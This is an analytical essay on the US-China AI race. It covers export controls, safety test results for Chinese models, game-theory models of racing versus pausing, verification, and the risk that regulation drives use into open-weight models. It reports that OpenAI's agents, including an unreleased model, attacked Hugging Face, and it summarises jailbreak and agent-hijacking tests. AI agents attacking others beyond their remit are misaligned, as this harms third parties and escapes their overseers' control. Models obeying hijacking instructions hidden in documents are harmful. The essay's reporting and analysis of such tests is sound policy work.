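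It's hard to tell how much of China's progress comes from copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The article suggests that the weak results of Moonshot's model on cyberattack tests support the accusation. But a lab with less computing power, or one that tuned its model to popular benchmarks, could get the same results without copying anyone.

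The record of the controls can be read in two ways. Chinese labs have stayed within 14 months of the frontier even though the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap for open-weight models at six to ten months in early 2025 and has since put it at four to seven. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Critics conclude that the scarcity of chips has made Chinese labs more efficient and given China a reason to build its own. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the nearest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

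Anthropic believes Chinese labs kept up through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, so closing those routes would widen the gap. It adds that more efficient methods multiply computing power instead of replacing it, and that finding them takes many experiments. Anthropic competes with these labs and would gain from the limits it recommends, but others can check its prediction. If the November rule holds and the gap doesn't grow in 2027, the critics will look right. Epoch's analysis of Chinese hardware suggests an effect between the two extremes, because developers who can't get Western chips can still train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

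### Which labs are more careful

Chinese models have generally had weaker safeguards against misuse, although the newest ones do better. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, published the best-known result in September 2025 (NIST, 2025). Testers sent models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

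In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 obviously malicious requests for help with cyberattacks that the testers wrote, with or without whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. But it never refused when they gave it ten technical tasks that involved building attacks, with up to 300 turns for each. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

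CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American models.

A model that accepts dangerous requests is less useful to an attacker if it can't carry them out well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any code. The strongest models achieved this on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company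 network in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models, tested with some of their safeguards switched off, completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

CAISI did not test the models' safeguards under quite the same conditions. It tested American models with their companies' filters switched on, as the public gets them. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its service. This is a fair test of what a criminal could obtain, since GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, but it is a weaker test of how carefully Z.ai runs its service.

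Chinese labs also publish less about their safety testing. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A lab can test in private, so publication is a better measure of openness than of care. But outsiders have little reason to trust that a lab is testing if it publishes no results.

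None of these tests measures how well a lab controls its own AI, which matters most if the fear is a disastrous accident. American labs fall short here too. OpenAI, for example, missed weeks of warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face. This doesn't show that OpenAI is more careless than its Chinese competitors, because more capable agents can cause more trouble and OpenAI let outside investigators in. But the leading country's best-documented failure was a basic one, which is a reason not to assume that it is also the more careful country.

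The US government's record is also uneven. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, which affected most of the government's AI staff, including people working on safety.

### The case for a democratic lead, and the replies

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI could do that work instead. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to monitor ethnic minorities. It also fears that AI could give such governments a military advantage. If a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the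 Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. Anthropic says its concern is with authoritarian government, not the Chinese people.

Anthropic also argues that an American lead would help safety, because closely matched labs have more reason to release models without proper tests, and their governments have more reason to avoid regulating them. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

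One reply is that any country can abuse this kind of power. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could empower dictators at home. Elections, courts and a free press give Americans ways to resist that Chinese citizens lack, so the two governments aren't equally dangerous. But Anthropic's point about enforcers also applies to democracies. Officials who refuse unlawful orders help protect against a president who wants to stay in power, and AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. A democracy's lead in AI protects people only if something also limits how its government can use that AI.

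Another reply is that Chinese leaders don't want to lose control of AI either. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both countries have expressed concern about the technology. A ruling party that values control so highly has an obvious reason to avoid AI it can't control. The two governments therefore share an interest in keeping control of AI, but wanting control doesn't give them the technical means to keep it. Anthropic accepts that more Chinese researchers and policy experts now worry about safety, but says their concern has not yet led to practices as good as those in American labs.

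Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that China shows little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with a commercial interest in the story. In written testimony for a US House committee, Kyle Chan likewise said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare and other sectors, not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

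This is reasonable evidence about stated policy, but it can't rule out a secret programme, and Chinese companies may pursue frontier AI whatever their government's priorities. The policy could also change. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting there is a race.

Chan's account also leaves part of Anthropic's worry unanswered. A government that wants AI throughout the economy can also use it throughout the police, and Chan says that China's military and security agencies have long wanted to use it. But a longer American lead would do little to stop this, because surveillance and censorship depend more on cheap, reliable AI than on the best model. The lead matters more for threats that depend on being first, such as finding software flaws before anyone can fix them.

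### What a government values and what its models do

People easily confuse a government's values with the behaviour of its country's models, partly because they use the word "aligned" for both. In the 2025 tests, NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American reference models did. That matters to anyone who relies on them for news about China, but a company elsewhere can download such a model and retrain it. GLM-5.2's answers to biology questions show that it has a weak safeguard, and there is no reason to think the Party wanted that. A model can also pass every safety test and still help a government, Chinese or American, search through surveillance footage.

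Whether a rival's values or its safety practices matter more depends on whether developers learn to control powerful AI. If they do, AI will serve the aims of whoever runs it, and a Chinese lead would be worrying even if Chinese labs were very careful. If they don't, AI may pursue goals that no government chose, and a careless lab in California would be about as dangerous as one in Beijing.

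## Does a rival justify going faster?

A rival justifies going faster only if losing the lead would be worse than the extra danger of hurrying. Advocates of speed usually treat the lead as decisive. In March 2026 The Free Press published Cowen's essay "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" and conceded in the subheading that the government may be tempted to put the brakes on AI, but added, "Unfortunately, our enemies won't."

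### The argument for racing

Cowen opposes both slowing AI and nationalising it. Private companies built the strongest models, even in China, and he expects that bureaucratic control would give competitors the lead. He also thinks that even without AI, countries would be in a dangerous arms race over hypersonic missiles, lasers and weapons in space.

He thinks an American victory could be dangerous. In the essay's closing paragraphs, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He therefore wants to combine fast development with careful military procurement and some of the anti-war movement's suspicion of American power.

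Politicians make a simpler version of the argument. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

People who want to win the race may worry about the rival's aims or its competence. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who worry about aims, argue that the United States and China want different world orders, and that AI gives a country more power to shape the one it wants. Cowen already sees a gain of this kind. In The Long Game's podcast *AI With a Western Soul (with Tyler Cowen)* (2026), he called the Western outlook of the smartest models "arguably the biggest soft power win in all of human history".

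People who fear AI itself also worry about competence. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander that if the AI safety community tries to slow AI progress, it will mostly slow the United States, and the outcome will then depend on how competent people elsewhere are. On this view, a safety-minded country should race *because* AI is dangerous.

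### Racing and slowing in one comparison

Both worries fit into a single calculation. Suppose the leading country has a 10% chance of losing its lead even if it races, and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it races and stays ahead. Slowing down would cut the 40% to 20% but make it easier for the rival to overtake. A rival in the lead would have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a safe future with the rival ahead would be worth half as much as a safe future with the present leader ahead. Nobody has measured these numbers, and they only illustrate the method.

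If a safe future under the present leader is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of either policy is

(1 − *o*)(1 − *c*) + *o*(1 − *k*)*v*,

where *o* is the chance that the rival overtakes, *c* is the leader's own risk of catastrophe, *k* is the rival's, and *v* is the relative value of a safe future led by the rival. Racing is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.56. Slowing is worth 0.8 − 0.6*o*, so it is the better policy as long as the rival's chance of overtaking stays below 40%.

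Changing one assumption at a time gives these limits:

| Assumption | Slowing is better while the rival's chance of overtaking is below |
|---|---|
| The original example | 40% |
| A rival-led future is worth nothing | about 33% |
| A rival-led future is worth just as much | 55% |
| The rival's risk of catastrophe is 40%, not 60% | 46% |
| Racing carries a 30% risk, not 40% | 25% |
| Slowing cuts the leader's risk only to 35%, not 20% | 20% |
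| Slowing doesn't cut the leader's risk at all | 10% |

People who disagree completely about the rival's values can still agree on a policy. If slowing would raise the chance of losing the lead from 10% to 25%, slowing is better whether a rival-led future is worth nothing or as much as any other. People who disagree about the rival's competence can agree too. Even if a rival in the lead were certain to cause a catastrophe, a rival-led future would again be worth nothing, so slowing would still be better unless it raised the chance of losing the lead above about 33%.

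The benefit of slowing matters more in this example. If the extra time doesn't make AI any safer, any increase in the chance of losing the lead is too much.

The formula can also account for Cowen's fear that the winner might misuse its power. If an American-led future were worth only 0.8 because the government might abuse its AI, both policies would lose value, but racing would lose more of its advantage. The limit would rise from 40% to about 43%.

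### Would slowing down lose the lead?

The chance of losing the lead depends on what the leader slows and on how long the slowdown lasts compared with the lead. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States could slow research, continue to deploy AI and still keep its lead. Its main advantage is computing power, and Parrack estimates that it has about nine times as much as China.

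Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The speed advantage is smaller because research is hard to split into parts that can run at the same time. If research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, as these figures imply, an American lab that halved its research computing would still work about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese one.

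A country can also use its spare computing power to run more copies of its models. If China used half its computing power for research, the United States could use the same amount for research and still have about 17 times as much left as China for deployment. Parrack suggests that the United States could then field several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker. If so, a slowdown in research would not necessarily mean military weakness.

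Parrack's argument assumes that pacing makes AI safer, so it addresses only one side of the comparison. It also depends on the advantage in chips lasting, and superior numbers may be poor protection against a model that can do something the defenders' models can't. But racing can cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks or months to training pauses and a cancelled release in 2026, so a steadier pace might not have slowed it much.

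A country could lose its lead in AI to theft, however fast it moves. Parrack cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the labs were not on course to protect their models against a foreign government. A slowdown would give them time to improve their security. An article in Lawfare adds that AI knowledge spreads quickly through copying and distillation, and that military competition in AI has no end point. If being first brings only a temporary advantage, coming second is less bad than the argument for racing assumes.

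The comparison leaves out war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could cause a war, partly because governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Two countries might each think they were stronger, or one might fear that a sudden advance would let the other find its submarines and destroy its nuclear deterrent. Even if mistaken, that fear could make that country quick to attack in a crisis. *Please don't win the AI race* asks American readers to imagine that China's public models are six months ahead and that it is rumoured to have much better ones in secret. Americans would be alarmed, and there is no reason to expect Beijing to be calmer in the same position.

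### When two rivals can hold back

The rival in the comparison keeps the same pace and safety practices whatever the leader does. In a real race it would respond, and economists use game theory to study how. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

The best-known early model is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's "Racing to the Precipice", published in 2016. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits it with first formalising the race to the bottom, in which competitors spend less on safety to win. It also showed that knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger, because a team that sees it is slightly behind knows how much safety it would have to give up to get ahead.

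The players in that model don't watch each other over time and adjust, but the two firms in a newer model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), do. At any moment, each firm can choose a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). Safety research and institutions improve at a constant speed below one. There is no risk while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits, and the hazard stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models remain risky until safety catches up.

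A firm's profits are *e*<sup>*αA* − *βB*</sup>, where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. In the main example *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so a firm gains twice as much from its own progress as it loses from equal progress by its rival. Safety improves at half the maximum speed, and pacing here means moving along the safety line at that speed.

The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the true, possibly rising one. They find two cut-offs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety. In the example these are 0.5 and 1:

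| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race, and the two can't sustain pacing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Both can pace, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

The cut-offs come from comparing the hazard with the growth a firm gives up by slowing down. When both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra half unit of capability per unit of time. These gains partly cancel, leaving each firm with extra profit growth of 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is better even for the two firms together. A firm that slows down alone gives up twice as much growth, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is above 1.

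In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, yet each may refuse to go first. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader races, its expected profits are worth 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit. If it slows until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, they are worth 0.3396, so a leader that expects this won't slow down. But if the rival also paced after catching up, they would be worth about 0.370 by the same formulas. Compared with racing, the leader therefore loses 1.5% by slowing if the rival keeps racing and gains 7% if the rival paces too.

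Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety improved at 0.8 of the maximum speed instead of 0.5, the cut-offs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Greater patience also helps when the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later years. Pacing is harder if it starts too late. Once capability is far above the safety line, the leader prefers to race for ever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed to disaster.

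Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. In an extension of the paper's model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as when a lab uses an AI model internally before releasing it. A firm could race in secret during the delay and gain a lead before its rival could prevent it. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula shows that pacing can be sustained if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09, because secret racing is more tempting when the danger is smaller, so firms must be able to detect it sooner.

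Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track what firms are building. Their extension probably understates the need for this tracking, because it assumes a hidden model is harmless until its developer deploys it. But OpenAI's unreleased research model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The players in the model are firms that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government might care about the people a disaster would kill, which would make restraint easier. It might also fear losing its independence if it falls behind, whereas a firm in the model would only lose profits.

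### When a pause serves a country's own interest

To test the claim that a pause would always be against a country's interest, Roussel and colleagues model a race between countries in which the loser forfeits almost everything. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until developers can make it safe.

A frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause. On the paper's scale, winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C* for both sides. The chance of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15% if it raced, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a country's chance of winning.

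Suppose that losing is worth nothing, so that *W* is 1, and that the countries are equally advanced. With the paper's moderate level of technological uncertainty, its formulas give three outcomes:

- If *C* is below about 0.76, each country races whatever the other does.
- If *C* is between 0.76 and about 2.16, each prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to race if the other races.
- If *C* is higher, each pauses whatever the other does.

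At a *C* of 1, a catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it. Someone who places human extinction more than about twice that far below defeat would favour pausing even if the rival did not. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be nearly as bad as extinction would have a *C* close to zero, and would race.

When one side has a clear lead, the laggard is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win 75% of the time when both make the same choice, it is willing to pause alone once *C* passes about 0.58, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 1.64. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it, which is what opponents of a pause fear. Above 1.64, both pause.

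The two thresholds for equally advanced countries also depend on how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the loser would still keep 30% of the benefits, they fall from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 0.23 and 1.22.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They point to opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. But creating an institute is much easier than giving up a race, so this is weak evidence about what governments would do.

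The model also makes pausing look better than it is likely to be. In the model, a country that pauses cannot cause a catastrophe but can still win, and if both countries pause, each is as likely to win as if both had raced. These assumptions describe perfectly safe development better than they describe a ban.

### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two countries decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and whoever does so first takes nearly all the benefits. If it proves unsafe, both suffer the same ruin. The payoffs to the leader and the follower are

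*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* and *F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*,

where *V* is the value of the AI, *π* is the chance that it is safe, *D* is the cost of ruin, *I* is the cost of deployment and *S* is the follower's share of the benefits.

A country deploys if leading is better than following. Both countries suffer the same loss if the AI causes ruin, whichever one leads, so the size of that loss doesn't affect the choice. For example, suppose an AI is worth 100 to the leader and nothing to the follower, costs 6 to deploy, and has a 60% chance of being safe. If ruin means a loss of 150 for each country, the leader can expect −6 and the follower −60. If the loss is 1,500, they can expect −546 and −600. Leading is better by 54 in both cases, so each country would rather lead.

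Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases like these, in which a country deploys AI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. In the example, the region covers every AI worth between 10 and 110. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until the AI was worth 210. The region grows as the loss from ruin increases.

Fear of a careless rival makes this worse. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. Deploying first then gains it 0.2 × *D*, where *D* is the loss from ruin. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium. It is 30 when *D* is 150 and 300 when *D* is 1,500, so the country most afraid of AI has the most reason to hurry. Alexander reasons the same way. The weakness of this argument is that both countries can believe they are the more careful one, and at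 least one of them would be wrong.

Tan recommends reducing the prize for coming first, such as through a treaty that shares the benefits. In Tan's example, the follower would need to receive about 48% of the benefits for the leader to wait as long as the planner would. Another remedy is to make a country post a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed AI without independent safety certification. But the deposit would have to be twice the cost of ruin, and Tan accepts that this is impossible for a global catastrophe.

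### What the models disagree about

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other deploys immediately. If a country in the example were sure that its rival would also wait, it would expect −6 from deploying and zero from waiting, so it would wait. Tan's game then looks like the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's, where racing and restraint are both stable and which one occurs depends on the players' expectations.

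Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race has already begun. In a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage, but Tan replies that the study describes countries deciding whether to start a race. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given once a race is under way.

| | If one side waits | If a catastrophe becomes more likely or more costly |
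|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | The rival may pace too, and there is no risk below the safety line | Restraint becomes easier to sustain |
| Roussel and colleagues | The rival may pause or race | Both sides eventually prefer to pause |
| Tan | The rival deploys at once | A higher cost has no effect, or makes a side that thinks itself safer hurry |

The disagreement is therefore mostly about facts. If China would build superintelligence as fast as it could regardless of what Americans did, Tan's model would fit better, and an American slowdown would protect people only if the lead was long enough. If China is trying to keep up because it fears falling behind, an American slowdown could also slow China. The evidence on China's aims favours the second view for now, though it doesn't rule out the first.

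Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack gives some reason to doubt this. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. But calling for a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, and all four men run American companies, so their statements don't show how two governments would react.

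### How people behave in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step forward and unsafe development moved them one and a half. The points for each round depended on both choices:

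| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

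Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices, and it did not.

The payoffs help explain why the higher risk made little difference. In a nine-round game, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 when it is 90%. If both play unsafe in every round, each can expect only 27 points at the lower maximum risk and 7 at the higher.

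The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players imitated their rivals. In one version of the analysis, when a player had just played safe and was level in the race, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe next. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the same estimates imply that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The authors list several limits, including that they hadn't planned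 these analyses in advance and that the results don't establish cause and effect.

The game also leaves out the main reason to fear an AI race, which is that a catastrophe would hurt everyone. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would behave without one. And a government has advisers, spies and years to decide, unlike an online participant playing for points. The imitation result is still relevant to both sides of the debate, because it suggests that competitors may copy each other's restraint as well as their recklessness.

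### What an agreement would have to verify

If each side would slow down provided the other did, they could agree to slow down instead of racing. The agreement would work only if each side could catch the other cheating before the cheater gained too much. Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half speed, and one secretly continues at full speed. If the other takes six months to notice, the cheater gains three months of full-speed progress. China has trailed by about seven months on average, so the United States could stay ahead even if China cheated. China would be in a worse position if the United States cheated, because it would fall even further behind.

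The two countries would need to check at least three things. The easiest is probably how much computing power each has, because large data centres are visible from space and use a great deal of electricity. The second, what the chips are being used for, is harder to check. Parrack's version of pacing limits the computing power that labs use for research but not what they use to serve customers, and the same chips can often do either. Inspectors would therefore need records from the chips or access to the sites. The third is the capability of unreleased models, which evaluators could test inside the labs, but each government would worry that foreign inspectors might steal the models.

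Tan expects monitoring to discourage a race only for a while. As long as it shows that neither side is close to deploying very powerful AI, both can take the time to be careful. But it may also show a country that its rival is about to win, which would give that country a reason to deploy an unsafe system first. Tan would therefore combine verification with a guaranteed share of the benefits for the loser.

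An agreement may also require the leader to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down while the follower races until the two are level, and then both hold back. Anthropic wants the United States to extend its lead first and then negotiate from strength. A deal that froze the present gap would suit Washington better, but Beijing would have to accept second place permanently. Chinese experts quoted by Qi already suspect that both sides of the American debate about slowing down want to contain China and preserve American dominance.

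### What the United States and China have agreed

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI between the two countries. But after a summit in September, Axios reported, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. If AI agents from one country attacked a company in the other, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the governments would need a quick way to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, and the channel could provide one.

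Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

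None of these reported commitments limits how fast either country can train stronger models, caps its computing power or lets inspectors into its labs. The promise about military decisions addresses one way a race could lead to war, but neither side has a published way to check that the other is keeping it. The talks have made it easier for the two governments to discuss a slowdown, but have not yet given either one reason to believe the other would carry it out.

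## Will regulation push AI into open models that are harder to monitor?

To set a pace for AI, a government has to keep people within reach of its rules. Cowen's third objection, in Marginal Revolution, is that a central regulator might push development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor, "and inefficiently so". People would then have worse models as well as weaker oversight.

Displacement can start when a rule makes supervised AI services more expensive, slower to arrive or less useful. Some users and developers may then switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as an open-weight model, a service in another country or an unreported project. This leaves the regulator with tighter control over a smaller share of AI. But a rule that burdens services only slightly may drive nobody away, and a company that switches from one supervised service to another is still under supervision.

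### What a regulator can still see

Publishing a model's weights weakens some kinds of oversight much more than others:

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Watching training | Possible, because large runs need large, visible data centres | Possible for the original run, but later retraining takes far less computing power and is easy to hide |
| Watching use | Possible, because every request passes through the company's servers | Impossible for copies on private machines |
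| Recalling the model | Possible, because the company can switch it off | Impossible once other people have copies |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists other powers that a developer loses over any downloaded copy of a model. The developer can no longer limit how much each customer uses it, cut off access, improve the safeguards or investigate abuse. Whoever has the copy can build it into an autonomous agent and share that agent with others, and the developer may never know.

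Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored, though. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through companies that host them. A government could require those hosts to keep records and ban abusers, just as it could with OpenAI or Anthropic. The share of AI use that nobody can monitor is therefore smaller than the share that runs on open-weight models.

### How much use would have to move

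Suppose, purely for illustration, that supervised use of AI causes 1 unit of harm and that a rule would halve it. The same use would cause 4 units if nobody supervised it. If a share *m* of use moves out of the regulator's reach, total harm becomes

0.5(1 − *m*) + 4*m* = 0.5 + 3.5*m*.

This is more than the original 1 unit once *m* is above one seventh, or about 14%. More generally, if the rule cuts supervised harm by a fraction *r* and unsupervised use is *u* times as harmful as supervised use was before the rule, the rule backfires when *m* is greater than *r*/(*u* − 1 + *r*):

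| Cut in supervised harm | Unsupervised use twice as harmful | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% | 5% |
| 90% | 47% | 23% | 9% |

When a rule improves safety only slightly, even a small shift of users to open models that are harder to monitor can cancel the benefit. Cowen should worry most about rules that annoy many users and barely improve safety.

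Who moves also matters. The formula assumes that the people who move are no more dangerous than the people who stay. If a tenth of use caused half of the harm, and only the users responsible for it moved, the rule in the original example would backfire once about 3% of all use had moved. If hospitals moved because they wanted to keep patient records on their own computers, far more use could move before the rule backfired.

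Cowen's objection applies only to people who switch to open models because of the rule. A criminal whom Anthropic's safeguards already block has a reason to use an open-weight model today. This weakens the objection, since many of the most dangerous users may have switched before the rule takes effect.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority created a natural experiment when it blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares the work of more than 36,000 software developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It uses public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for four working days before the ban began and four after. A change seen only among the Italian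 developers would probably be due to the ban.

Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the amount or quality of code Italians produced, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may struggle to spot ChatGPT's mistakes, but they can't rule out that ChatGPT was distracting them.

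Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without it. Virtual private networks (VPNs) can make a user appear to be in another country, and Google's index of searches about them was about 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and 21 points higher on average over the week. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' addresses, rose by about 9%, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed.

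An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a more dramatic result, a fall of around 50% in Italian developers' output in the first two working days. That figure covered only how often developers who listed an employer or other organisation published finished software. Broader measures of their output showed no significant fall, and neither did any measure for developers without an affiliation. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure is not a sound basis for arguing against regulation.

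The Italian case is good evidence that people quickly try to evade a ban, but not that they switch to open models. Someone who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was still using OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could monitor and block them. Italians could also turn to legal alternatives such as GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. The study doesn't measure what share of ChatGPT's users evaded the ban, so we can't compare that share with the one seventh in the example. A ban is also much harsher than a rule that requires testing but leaves the service running.

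### The suspension of Fable 5

The closest test with a frontier model was the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the government's order covered only foreign nationals. But Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) called the order the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model, rather than chip shipments or transfers of model weights.

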